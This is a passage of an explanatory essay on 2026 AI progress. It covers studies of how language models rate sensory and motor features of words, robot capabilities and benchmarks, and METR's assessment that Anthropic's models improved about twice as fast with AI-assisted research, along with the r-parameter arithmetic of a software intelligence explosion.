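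People don't fully agree on such ratings, so the researchers checked whether a model agreed with a person less than another person did. The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Type of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

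Only GPT-4 succeeded on any of the sensory and motor features. It did well on touch, sight, taste and sensations inside the body, but not on hearing or smell.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, reports the size of the gap for the two OpenAI models. It uses a correlation that equals 1 when a model and people rank the words in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 on the features with no direct link to the body and 0.57 on the sensory and motor ones. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.64 and 0.35.

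The published study also compared how the words related to one another, such as whether "pasta" was closer to "noodles" than to "roses", as it should be. On this measure, the OpenAI models were only slightly less humanlike on sensory features than on non-bodily ones, but much less humanlike on motor features. Google's models did about equally badly on both. Xu and colleagues suggest that writers seldom describe which muscles an action uses, or that people learn about movement mainly by moving.

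Images seemed to help, since the largest differences between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were on features that people associate with vision. GPT-3.5's ratings of how easily people can picture a word had a correlation of 0.26 with human ratings, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 was also much better on touch, perhaps because people can often see how something would feel. The strength of a feature's link to vision explained about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26 per cent of the variation in the difference between Google's two models.

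This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, an open model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images are probably not the only way to narrow the gap. Another way is to train directly on human answers. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which training a model on some of the sensory ratings substantially improved its predictions of the rest.

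### Newer models, and what the ratings measure

Xu's team tested its four main models in 2023 and early 2024. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a similar rating task with 751 nouns, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, while the ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.89. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

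The same models did much worse when the prompt didn't specify which features to consider. The researchers gave them 293 abstract words, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They then sorted the answers into categories such as emotion, social life and physical experience, and compared each word's mix of categories with the mix in people's answers. The highest correlation between a model and people was 0.37, compared with 0.97 between groups of people. In a second experiment with different words, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states, and larger models weren't reliably closer to people.

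So the models can describe how people connect ideas to bodies and feelings when asked, but they don't use those connections in the same way by default. This might make them worse at writing novels or counselling people, though it isn't obvious why it would affect their work on proofs or tax returns.

Both experiments measure how closely a model resembles people, not how able it is. A system could be wrong about how much people use their torsos when they think of "dance" and still be a better lawyer than any human. Ellie Pavlick's *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if researchers can't measure any difference between a model with grounding and one without, they have little basis for saying that grounding matters for the question they are studying. Here they can measure a difference, but nobody has shown that it limits what models can achieve intellectually. The difference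 deserves more weight in the physical world, where an error about movement could spoil a plan.

### What AI researchers thought in 2025

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by 24 researchers on the future of AI research. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents to an accompanying survey thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

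This result supports LeCun on scaling, but the question didn't ask whether AI needs a body. A respondent who thought models needed lasting memory, better reasoning or new mathematics would have given the same answer as one who thought they needed a body. AAAI (2025) treats embodied AI and AGI in separate chapters. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* does say, however, that systems for speech and images still lack a deeper understanding of physical reality.

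Brooks chaired the report's chapter on AI perception and reality, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. About two-thirds of the survey's respondents were academics and only 19 per cent worked for companies, so it is weaker evidence of opinion inside the firms building the largest models. The survey also came before GPT-5 and later developments, including the 2026 proofs. Some respondents may have changed their minds, and the "current approach" has itself changed as companies have relied more on reinforcement learning and large groups of agents.

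### LeCun's predictions and the results since 2025

LeCun tells Manyika there is "no question" that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he gives no date and says the field first needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. He expects AI to remain a tool for scientists for a long time, with people choosing the research topics much as a supervisor does for a doctoral student. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

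GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 counts against one part of this view. LeCun says developers must train a language model for every situation it may encounter, and that an unfamiliar version of a question can make it look stupid. Astra worked out the rules of the hidden games without having trained on them, though it may have practised on similar games.

The mathematical results are harder to judge. LeCun accepts that models can learn well from proofs and programs because a computer can check them, and he expects AI to become better than people at solving individual problems. People also chose the targets for both famous proofs, as he would expect. The Navier–Stokes proof is still awkward for him, since OpenAI's agents found a long argument before they had a finished Lean version to check. He regards generating many answers and picking the best as a very primitive form of search, and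 thinks a system should search through abstract descriptions instead of words. Language-model agents seem to have achieved much more with written reasoning than one would expect from that criticism.

LeCun could reply that the successes of 2026 don't refute his claims about pure language models, because he says that a system which generates many answers and uses a second network to choose among them is no longer a pure language model. But AI companies now sell models that reason at length, take in images and use tools, so a prediction about pure language models is little help in judging when software will outsmart people.

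The freelance projects support LeCun's argument better. GPT-5.5's malformed bathroom model is what we might expect from a system that has learned how rooms look but little about solid objects. But Claude Fable 5 improved on earlier models' engagement rings without Anthropic switching to his architecture. The failures in law on the GDPx test don't support his case for video.

LeCun could still be right that software needs a new kind of world model before it can plan well in unfamiliar physical surroundings. Robots test this more directly than drawings do, because a robot that misjudges an object's weight will drop it.

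## Robots in 2026: what changes when the software is given a body

By that test, AI systems are much further behind people than their mathematical results would suggest. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, that a toddler's ability to see and move is harder to reproduce than an adult's skill at board games. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. More recently, Physical Intelligence, a startup that develops AI for robots, pointed out that AlphaGo could beat a champion at Go but couldn't move the stones, and that language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't write down the answers with a pencil.

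Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years seeing, moving and catching things, and natural selection refined the parts of the brain that do this. Abstract reasoning is recent, perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Picking up a cup feels effortless because the brain does so much of the work unconsciously, while algebra feels hard because the brain has so little machinery for it. An engineer therefore has far more to reproduce in a robot that picks up cups than in software that does algebra.

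This helps explain why people misjudge which tasks are hard for machines, but it is a poor guide to what machines will learn next. Hearing and running are ancient skills, yet software now transcribes speech well and robots can outrun people. Legal work is very recent by evolutionary standards, but every model scored zero on it in the GDPx test. The paradox also depends on which examples people choose. They notice the contrast between chess and laundry, but rarely mention tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as telling a cat from a dog, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

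Machines seem to improve faster at skills that are easier to practice. Software has improved very quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check huge numbers of attempts. Robots have made their most impressive progress on movements that developers can train in simulation.

### A record sprint and a can of Coke

In August 2026 a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. It then won the final in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026), almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The same robot had won a year earlier in 21.50 seconds, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

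Stopping was harder than running. ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026) reports that after the 8.86-second run, the robot hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell over with sparks flying from its waist.

Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that people, himself included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. He said robots can do acrobatics that few humans could manage, but picking up a Coke can is "very, very difficult". Another robotics executive, Brian Machado, said dancing is easier because "the floor doesn't do anything". A can may slide or tip over when a gripper touches it, and a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently.

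Developers can simulate a running track accurately, so a robot can practise on a virtual one far faster than real time. Hindustan Times reports that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls the result the "blind gymnast" problem. The robot performs its routine superbly until it meets an unexpected obstacle, such as a kerb or a small child.

### Language models at the controls

In 2022, Google researchers used a language model to break chores into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to turn each step into movement. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how the researchers built a vision-language-action model the next year that controlled the robot directly. They took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given a camera image and an instruction, the new model produced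 numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. The largest version could send only one to three commands a second. Later models of this type are smaller and faster, but worse at planning and at coping with new surroundings.

OpenAI didn't design GPT-6 Astra for physical work. In September 2026 Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm, gave it paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five iterations the painting was remarkably good. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) says that the arm cost about $150 and that Astra planned where to start and used a camera to follow its progress. However, an employee of the company that sells Astra posted the demonstration, and one painting can't show how often such attempts fail.

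Robocurve, an independent tester, provides better evidence. Astra, controlling a pair of robot arms, put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, whereas Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had succeeded only 5 per cent of the time. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in just 2 of 20 attempts. It could find the right place but could seldom make the last small adjustment.

Other tests show a similar pattern. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which Astra briefly had the highest average score. Astra did very well at arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but badly at inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models were more precise but had trouble when the meaning of the task changed. With a few more precision tasks in the set, a different model would have had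 the highest average.

Astra's lead looks larger in an Nvidia simulation. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded on 74.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 51.0 per cent for the best specialised model on the leaderboard. Astra's setup cost about $36 in computing per successful task. A cheaper Astra setup succeeded 66.3 per cent of the time and averaged over 18 seconds per response, while specialised models take milliseconds.

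Long pauses matter less for a fixed arm than for a robot that has to balance. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimates that controlling a four-legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Language models produced 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so the researchers had to pause the simulation while each model responded. Even with the pauses, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

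Better controls can save a lot of time without a better model. In an experiment by Robocurve, Astra had to stand three bottles upright and succeeded in five of ten attempts. With new tools for adjusting the speed and sending several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Such tools are part of the harness, which can make as much difference to a robot as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

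A test of nine language models by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, gives the clearest picture of where things stood in late 2026. Each model wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they racked five dishes in total. The robot moved boxes only by pressing them between its palms. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the version OpenAI had released less than three months earlier.

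Language models are already very good at the intellectual side of robotics. In a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times as fast as the best human team at tasks that involved programming a robot dog. It still had trouble getting the dog to move a beach ball precisely.

### Robots at work

About five million industrial robots were operating in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Most repeat programmed movements and make no decisions. Humanoids are much rarer. The Swedish business site Realtid cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that manufacturers shipped about 19,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Most orders were for one or two robots, which suggests customers were trying them out. Over 60 per cent of shipments in that period were for entertainment,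 data collection or research, according to Hindustan Times.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews what robots could do without a person controlling them. The table combines two of its cases with results from the Robot Olympics, a set of simple tasks, and from a later trial of household chores.

| Robot and task | Success rate | Speed or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arms picking varied items | Over 99% | Close to human speed; people deal with the rare failures |
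| Humanoid sorting packages for an hour | Over 95% | About four times slower than a worker |
| Humanoids tidying, folding towels and making beds | 56% | 30 homes where the robots had not trained |
| Robots doing ten Robot Olympics tasks | 52% | Four to ten times slower than people on almost all of them |

Success falls as the surroundings become less predictable. A company can design a warehouse around its robots, but a family won't rearrange its kitchen to suit one. The 56 per cent result comes from the robot maker Figure, which counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. A version not trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded in 9 per cent of trials.

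A slow robot can still be useful if it works overnight. In a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory, a Figure humanoid moved over 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. But it did only one job in one place, and BMW put up extra safety barriers. Xiaomi's president called the humanoids in his car factory "interns". Two of them did 90 per cent of a job in three hours, and people had to help with the rest.

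Home robots also rely on human help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports the company's claim that its laundry robot ran on its own 92 per cent of the time. In an eight-hour shift, the other 8 per cent comes to about 38 minutes. The startup 1X advertises its NEO home robot for $20,000 and lets owners book a remote human expert for difficult chores.

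Astra can use a robot to do some housework in an unfamiliar room. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system in which Astra directed a humanoid robot around a kitchen it hadn't seen before. The robot threw away spoiled milk and found a person's tablets in a drawer. The researchers have shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, and part of their video runs at 14 times normal speed.

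### Why physical skill lags

The shortage of data is probably the most important cause. Developers trained language models on text that people had already written, but nobody has a comparable record of the forces and movements people use to plumb a bathroom. Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) describes one of the larger attempts to fill the gap, which pools over a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. AgiBot, a Chinese manufacturer, has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" with a mock convenience store where people operate robots by remote control. The startup Asimov pays people to wear sensors at their normal jobs. Figure's jump from 9 to 56 per cent suggests that recordings of people can help a great deal, so the shortage may ease quickly.

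Robot hands are hard to build as well as to control. Second Thoughts says a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and that no robot hand matches its combination of flexibility, strength, sensitivity and durability. A person can find a grain of sand by touch. However, touch may matter less than engineers assumed. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says he expected robots to need force sensors to turn a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after people had guided them through each task many times.

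Practice on real objects is slow. According to Winston Zou of Inspire-Robots, a robot hand needs an average of 10,000 attempts to learn a new skill, such as picking up an egg without breaking it. At one minute per attempt, that would take about a week without a break. Simulation is much faster, but it is less reliable for cloth and other things that change shape. A skill also doesn't transfer easily to a different machine. In Robohub's article, the roboticist Wai-keung Fung says a fixed arm can reach across a table, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet to avoid falling over.

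Robot bodies also wear out. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. The motors in HomeBody's fingers overheated during long use. Running a program doesn't damage it, so software companies have little experience with this kind of failure.

A robot strong enough for heavy work can also injure the people around it, and stopping it isn't always safe. Second Thoughts points out that a self-driving car in trouble can pull over, while a robot that suddenly freezes may topple mid-step or leave a pan on the stove. Companies can reduce the danger by making robots slower or weaker, or by confining them to their own area, but each of these measures makes the robots less useful.

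Remote control can hide the lag. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in 2024 while hidden human operators apparently controlled them. The robots were physically able to tend a bar, but their software couldn't do the job. *Introducing PhAIL* describes a fairer test, in which different AI models control the same arm and the person running the trial doesn't know which model is in use. The test measures how many items the robot picks per hour and how long it runs before a person has to step in.

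### One hundred steps without a mistake

Useful jobs usually have many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, a single failure ruins the job and failures are independent, then for a job with n steps:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a 100-step job only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will finish 90 per cent of the time, and to finish 99 per cent of the time it would need 99.99 per cent per step. Wan Bin of the robot company Keenon says that getting a robot to handle 50 or even 80 per cent of a task is fairly easy, but that 99.9 per cent reliability is a real test of engineering.

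Robots that can correct their mistakes do better than this calculation suggests. If a robot that gets 99 per cent of steps right notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, only one step in a thousand goes permanently wrong, and it finishes the job 90 per cent of the time. A model such as Astra could help most with these corrections. When HomeBody's hand misses an object, the robot tries another grip or moves its feet, and if that doesn't work, Astra makes a new plan.

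Robots can make mistakes that can't be undone. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the nine models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them broke it at least once. The chance of a mistake also grows over a long task on a computer, but there the software can usually save a copy of its files and go back to it.

### Two years, ten years or decades

Forecasts for robots vary widely. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the California lab Pantograph, expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He argues that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous actions, existing AI can combine them into complex tasks. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, thinks humanoids may need up to ten years to reach their "ChatGPT moment", when they suddenly become useful to ordinary people. Understanding AI expects that solving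 the remaining problems will take many years and "maybe even decades".

These three forecasts are about different events, so all of them could turn out to be right. A robot could build a copy of itself in a carefully arranged workshop years before an affordable robot could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and both could happen long before robots matched people at every trade.

There is still disagreement about whether better general AI will solve dexterity. Wang says robots plan large movements well but often fail in the last few centimetres or millimetres, much as Astra did with the puzzle piece. Gajewski's argument depends on someone fixing this soon. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could handle both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra is too slow for that, and too large to run on board a robot that may lose its internet connection. OpenAI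 has backed the general-AI approach by moving its robotics researchers into its main research team, but it also had strong financial reasons to reorganise, so the move is only modest evidence that the approach will work.

Wang's caution carries some weight because his company sells humanoids and would benefit from optimism. Academics who see rapid progress are cautious too. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin described a sharp improvement in the humanoids at RoboCup, which held a demonstration game with eleven robots on each side. But when asked whether humanoids were the best shape for useful work, he said the question assumed that humanoids already worked, which was "absolutely not the case" today.

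Robots have recently progressed both faster and slower than expected. Holson published the 15 Robot Olympics tasks in September 2025, expecting them to challenge the most capable robots, and Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten within three and a half months. In January 2026 he set harder ones, such as making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them. The quick success came from intensive practice on each task, including about eight hours of examples for turning a sock inside out. A general-purpose robot couldn't depend on that much practice for every new chore.

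### What software would lack without robots

If software surpassed every human expert while robots stayed as they were in 2026, physical work would limit the speed of many projects. For example, if a research project required four months of thinking and then six months of experiments, software that did the thinking a hundred times faster would shorten the project from ten months to just over six. Software would help more if it reduced the number of experiments, as a good chemist does by avoiding reactions that a poor one would try.

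Laboratories could probably do much of their work without humanoids. Berman and colleagues consider a fixed arm controlled by a language model already plausible for lab automation, since it doesn't have to balance and can wait for its next command. A laboratory can also arrange its equipment around the arm, as a warehouse does. Astra's difficulty fitting parts together would be a nuisance, but engineers could design self-aligning containers. People would still have to care for animals, repair instruments and improvise new apparatus.

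Chip factories already rely on machines to process silicon wafers and carry them from one stage to the next. AI software could design a better chip and send the instructions to an existing factory without any new robots. Production would still often take months because the wafers go through hundreds of steps. Skilled people would also have to install and maintain the equipment, and a new factory would take years to build.

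Construction is harder for robots because the site changes every day. Rivière and Denain found specialised robots for steps such as bricklaying, demolition and surveying, but none that can run a whole site. Hiring more people is difficult too, because the United States is already short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers. Brilliant software could improve the design and the schedule, but people would still have to do physical work such as pouring concrete.

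For a single project, hired people could do most of the physical work that software can't. Software could order parts, pay a laboratory to run tests and guide a worker through a phone camera. Robot companies already do the reverse when they pay remote operators to supply the judgement that their machines lack. But instructions can't replace manual skill, so a surgeon couldn't talk a beginner through a heart operation. Workers also need wages and sleep, and may refuse a job they think is dangerous or wrong.

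So a lack of robots would limit what very capable software could discover much less than how fast it could change the physical world. Companies that needed the same laboratory technicians would have to outbid one another, and training more takes years. Research on AI itself is less exposed to this problem because most of its experiments run on existing computers.

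## AI research done by AI: METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Almost everything an AI researcher does happens on a computer. She thinks of a change to the way a model learns, writes code to try it, runs the code on her company's chips and studies the scores. Software that could do all of this could improve its successors without using robots.

People now usually call the process behind Good's "intelligence explosion" recursive self-improvement, because each generation of AI builds a better one. In November 2026 METR published an attempt to measure how much AI was already speeding up AI research inside Anthropic.

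### Diminishing returns and the number r

Better AI makes the next improvement easier to find, but each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought compared these two effects in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The outcome depends on a quantity they call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When software efficiency doubles, a developer can get the same performance from half the computing power. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far.

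Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Once the software is twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so it gets through research twice as fast. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Therefore:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better. If r is exactly 1, the pace is constant.

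These ratios compound, so if the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about three years when r is 1.2, five years when it is 1, and 27 years when it is 0.7. The first case is a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone keep accelerating progress. In that case, the formula taken literally gives infinitely efficient software in under five years. No program can run on zero computing power, so r would have to fall at some point, but nobody knows how soon.

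Eth and Davidson concluded from the history of algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. The value of r is hard to estimate because companies keep most of their research private, and because their staff and computing power grew together in the past, which makes it difficult to tell how much each contributed.

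The formula also assumes that people no longer take part in the research. In 2026 they still did, so the loop METR studied was only partly closed.

### Eleven weeks of access

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

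*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic shared: benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the history of improvements in the company's algorithms. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

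METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much AI had contributed to any acceleration, and whether something was about to stop it.

### How METR got 1.9

Answering the first of these questions requires a measure that works for both old and new models. A single benchmark won't work, because early models score close to zero on hard benchmarks and recent models get nearly everything right on easy ones. A capabilities index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

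Epoch's method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. A simple form of the relationship is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* controls how sharply scores rise as models improve. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is one half. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results at once. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that were scored on both of their benchmarks, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

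METR then found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At its old pace, Anthropic would have needed about two years to make the progress it made in one.

METR's estimate is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic reported when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that the public couldn't use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Including the later models makes it much harder to argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. As thezvi points out, someone could argue this from the public models alone.

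The result also depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. So the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only one way of doing the analysis.

Any index of this kind has a deeper problem. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a month, which is meaningful only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one near the bottom. The formula depends on this assumption and can't be used to prove it.

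### From 1.9 to "about 2", and the 80 per cent

METR concludes overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Unlike the calculated 1.9, the estimate of two is a judgement. Most of the METR staff on the project reached it after weighing the index against the interviews and the internal data, and some disagreement remained.

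METR's team had expected less acceleration. They reasoned that progress had depended heavily on ever larger training runs and that research has diminishing returns, so a big acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something else. They changed their minds after seeing the evidence, which makes it less likely that they found only what they were looking for.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models. That leaves better research as the main explanation. Research can improve for reasons unrelated to AI, and METR thinks such reasons played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80 per cent.

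The 80 per cent applies to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. On the simplest reading, if the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without AI the pace would have been 1.2. METR calls the figure a guess, and nobody could test it by making half of Anthropic work without Claude for a year.

### A threshold at two

Whether the figure is slightly below or slightly above 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's work on research is a plausible cause. Before selling shares to the public, the company told investors that it "may imminently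 meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

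Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it made a borderline case sound settled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

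### Why a twelvefold gain counted for so little

Anthropic's own staff gave far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, people using the best internal model in October said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Infobae reports that people had put little effort into them, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. If an engineer writes 12 programs in the time one used to take, the other 11 may have been barely worth writing. They may also have to wait for the same chips, or for the same colleague to decide which results matter.

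People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at estimating their effect. In a May survey by METR (2026), METR's own staff, who knew about such results, reported smaller gains than any other group. In a separate review that month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

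Counting code is less subjective. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each added eight times as much code a day as in earlier years, though the company concedes that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that the gain is still large. He calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. To see roughly why, suppose that code and all other work contribute equally to research, so that output is proportional to the square root of their product. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be.

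| What the estimate measures | Who made it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own productivity, October 2026 | Anthropic staff, in Slack polls | about 12 |
| Code added per engineer per day, spring 2026 | Anthropic | 8 |
| A researcher's total output, from coding agents alone | Kwa | more than 2 |
| Growth of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 | METR | 1.9 |

Most of these figures could be right at once. Each row of the table measures the gain at a later stage between a person's work at the keyboard and the finished model, and some of the gain is lost at every stage.

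### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, but couldn't restore it. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Outsiders can check part of the trend by testing Anthropic's released models, but they don't have access to the unreleased models that raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. They also can't see METR's analysis of what might slow the research down, or most of the evidence behind the 80 per cent. METR admits that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

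Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show its rivals how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Both reasons are believable but hard to separate, since the same information would help a competitor and increase the danger. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

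Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. Investors might like an AI company whose product improves itself, but regulators might not, and the August report had leaned towards the lower figure. Neither incentive clearly explains the result.

A newer agreement gives outsiders a little more protection. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can still demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover.

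### Computing power for experiments

A common reason to doubt the feedback loop is that testing ideas requires chips. A million brilliant AI researchers sharing the computers of a few thousand people would spend much of their time waiting to run tests.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the point with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

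rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

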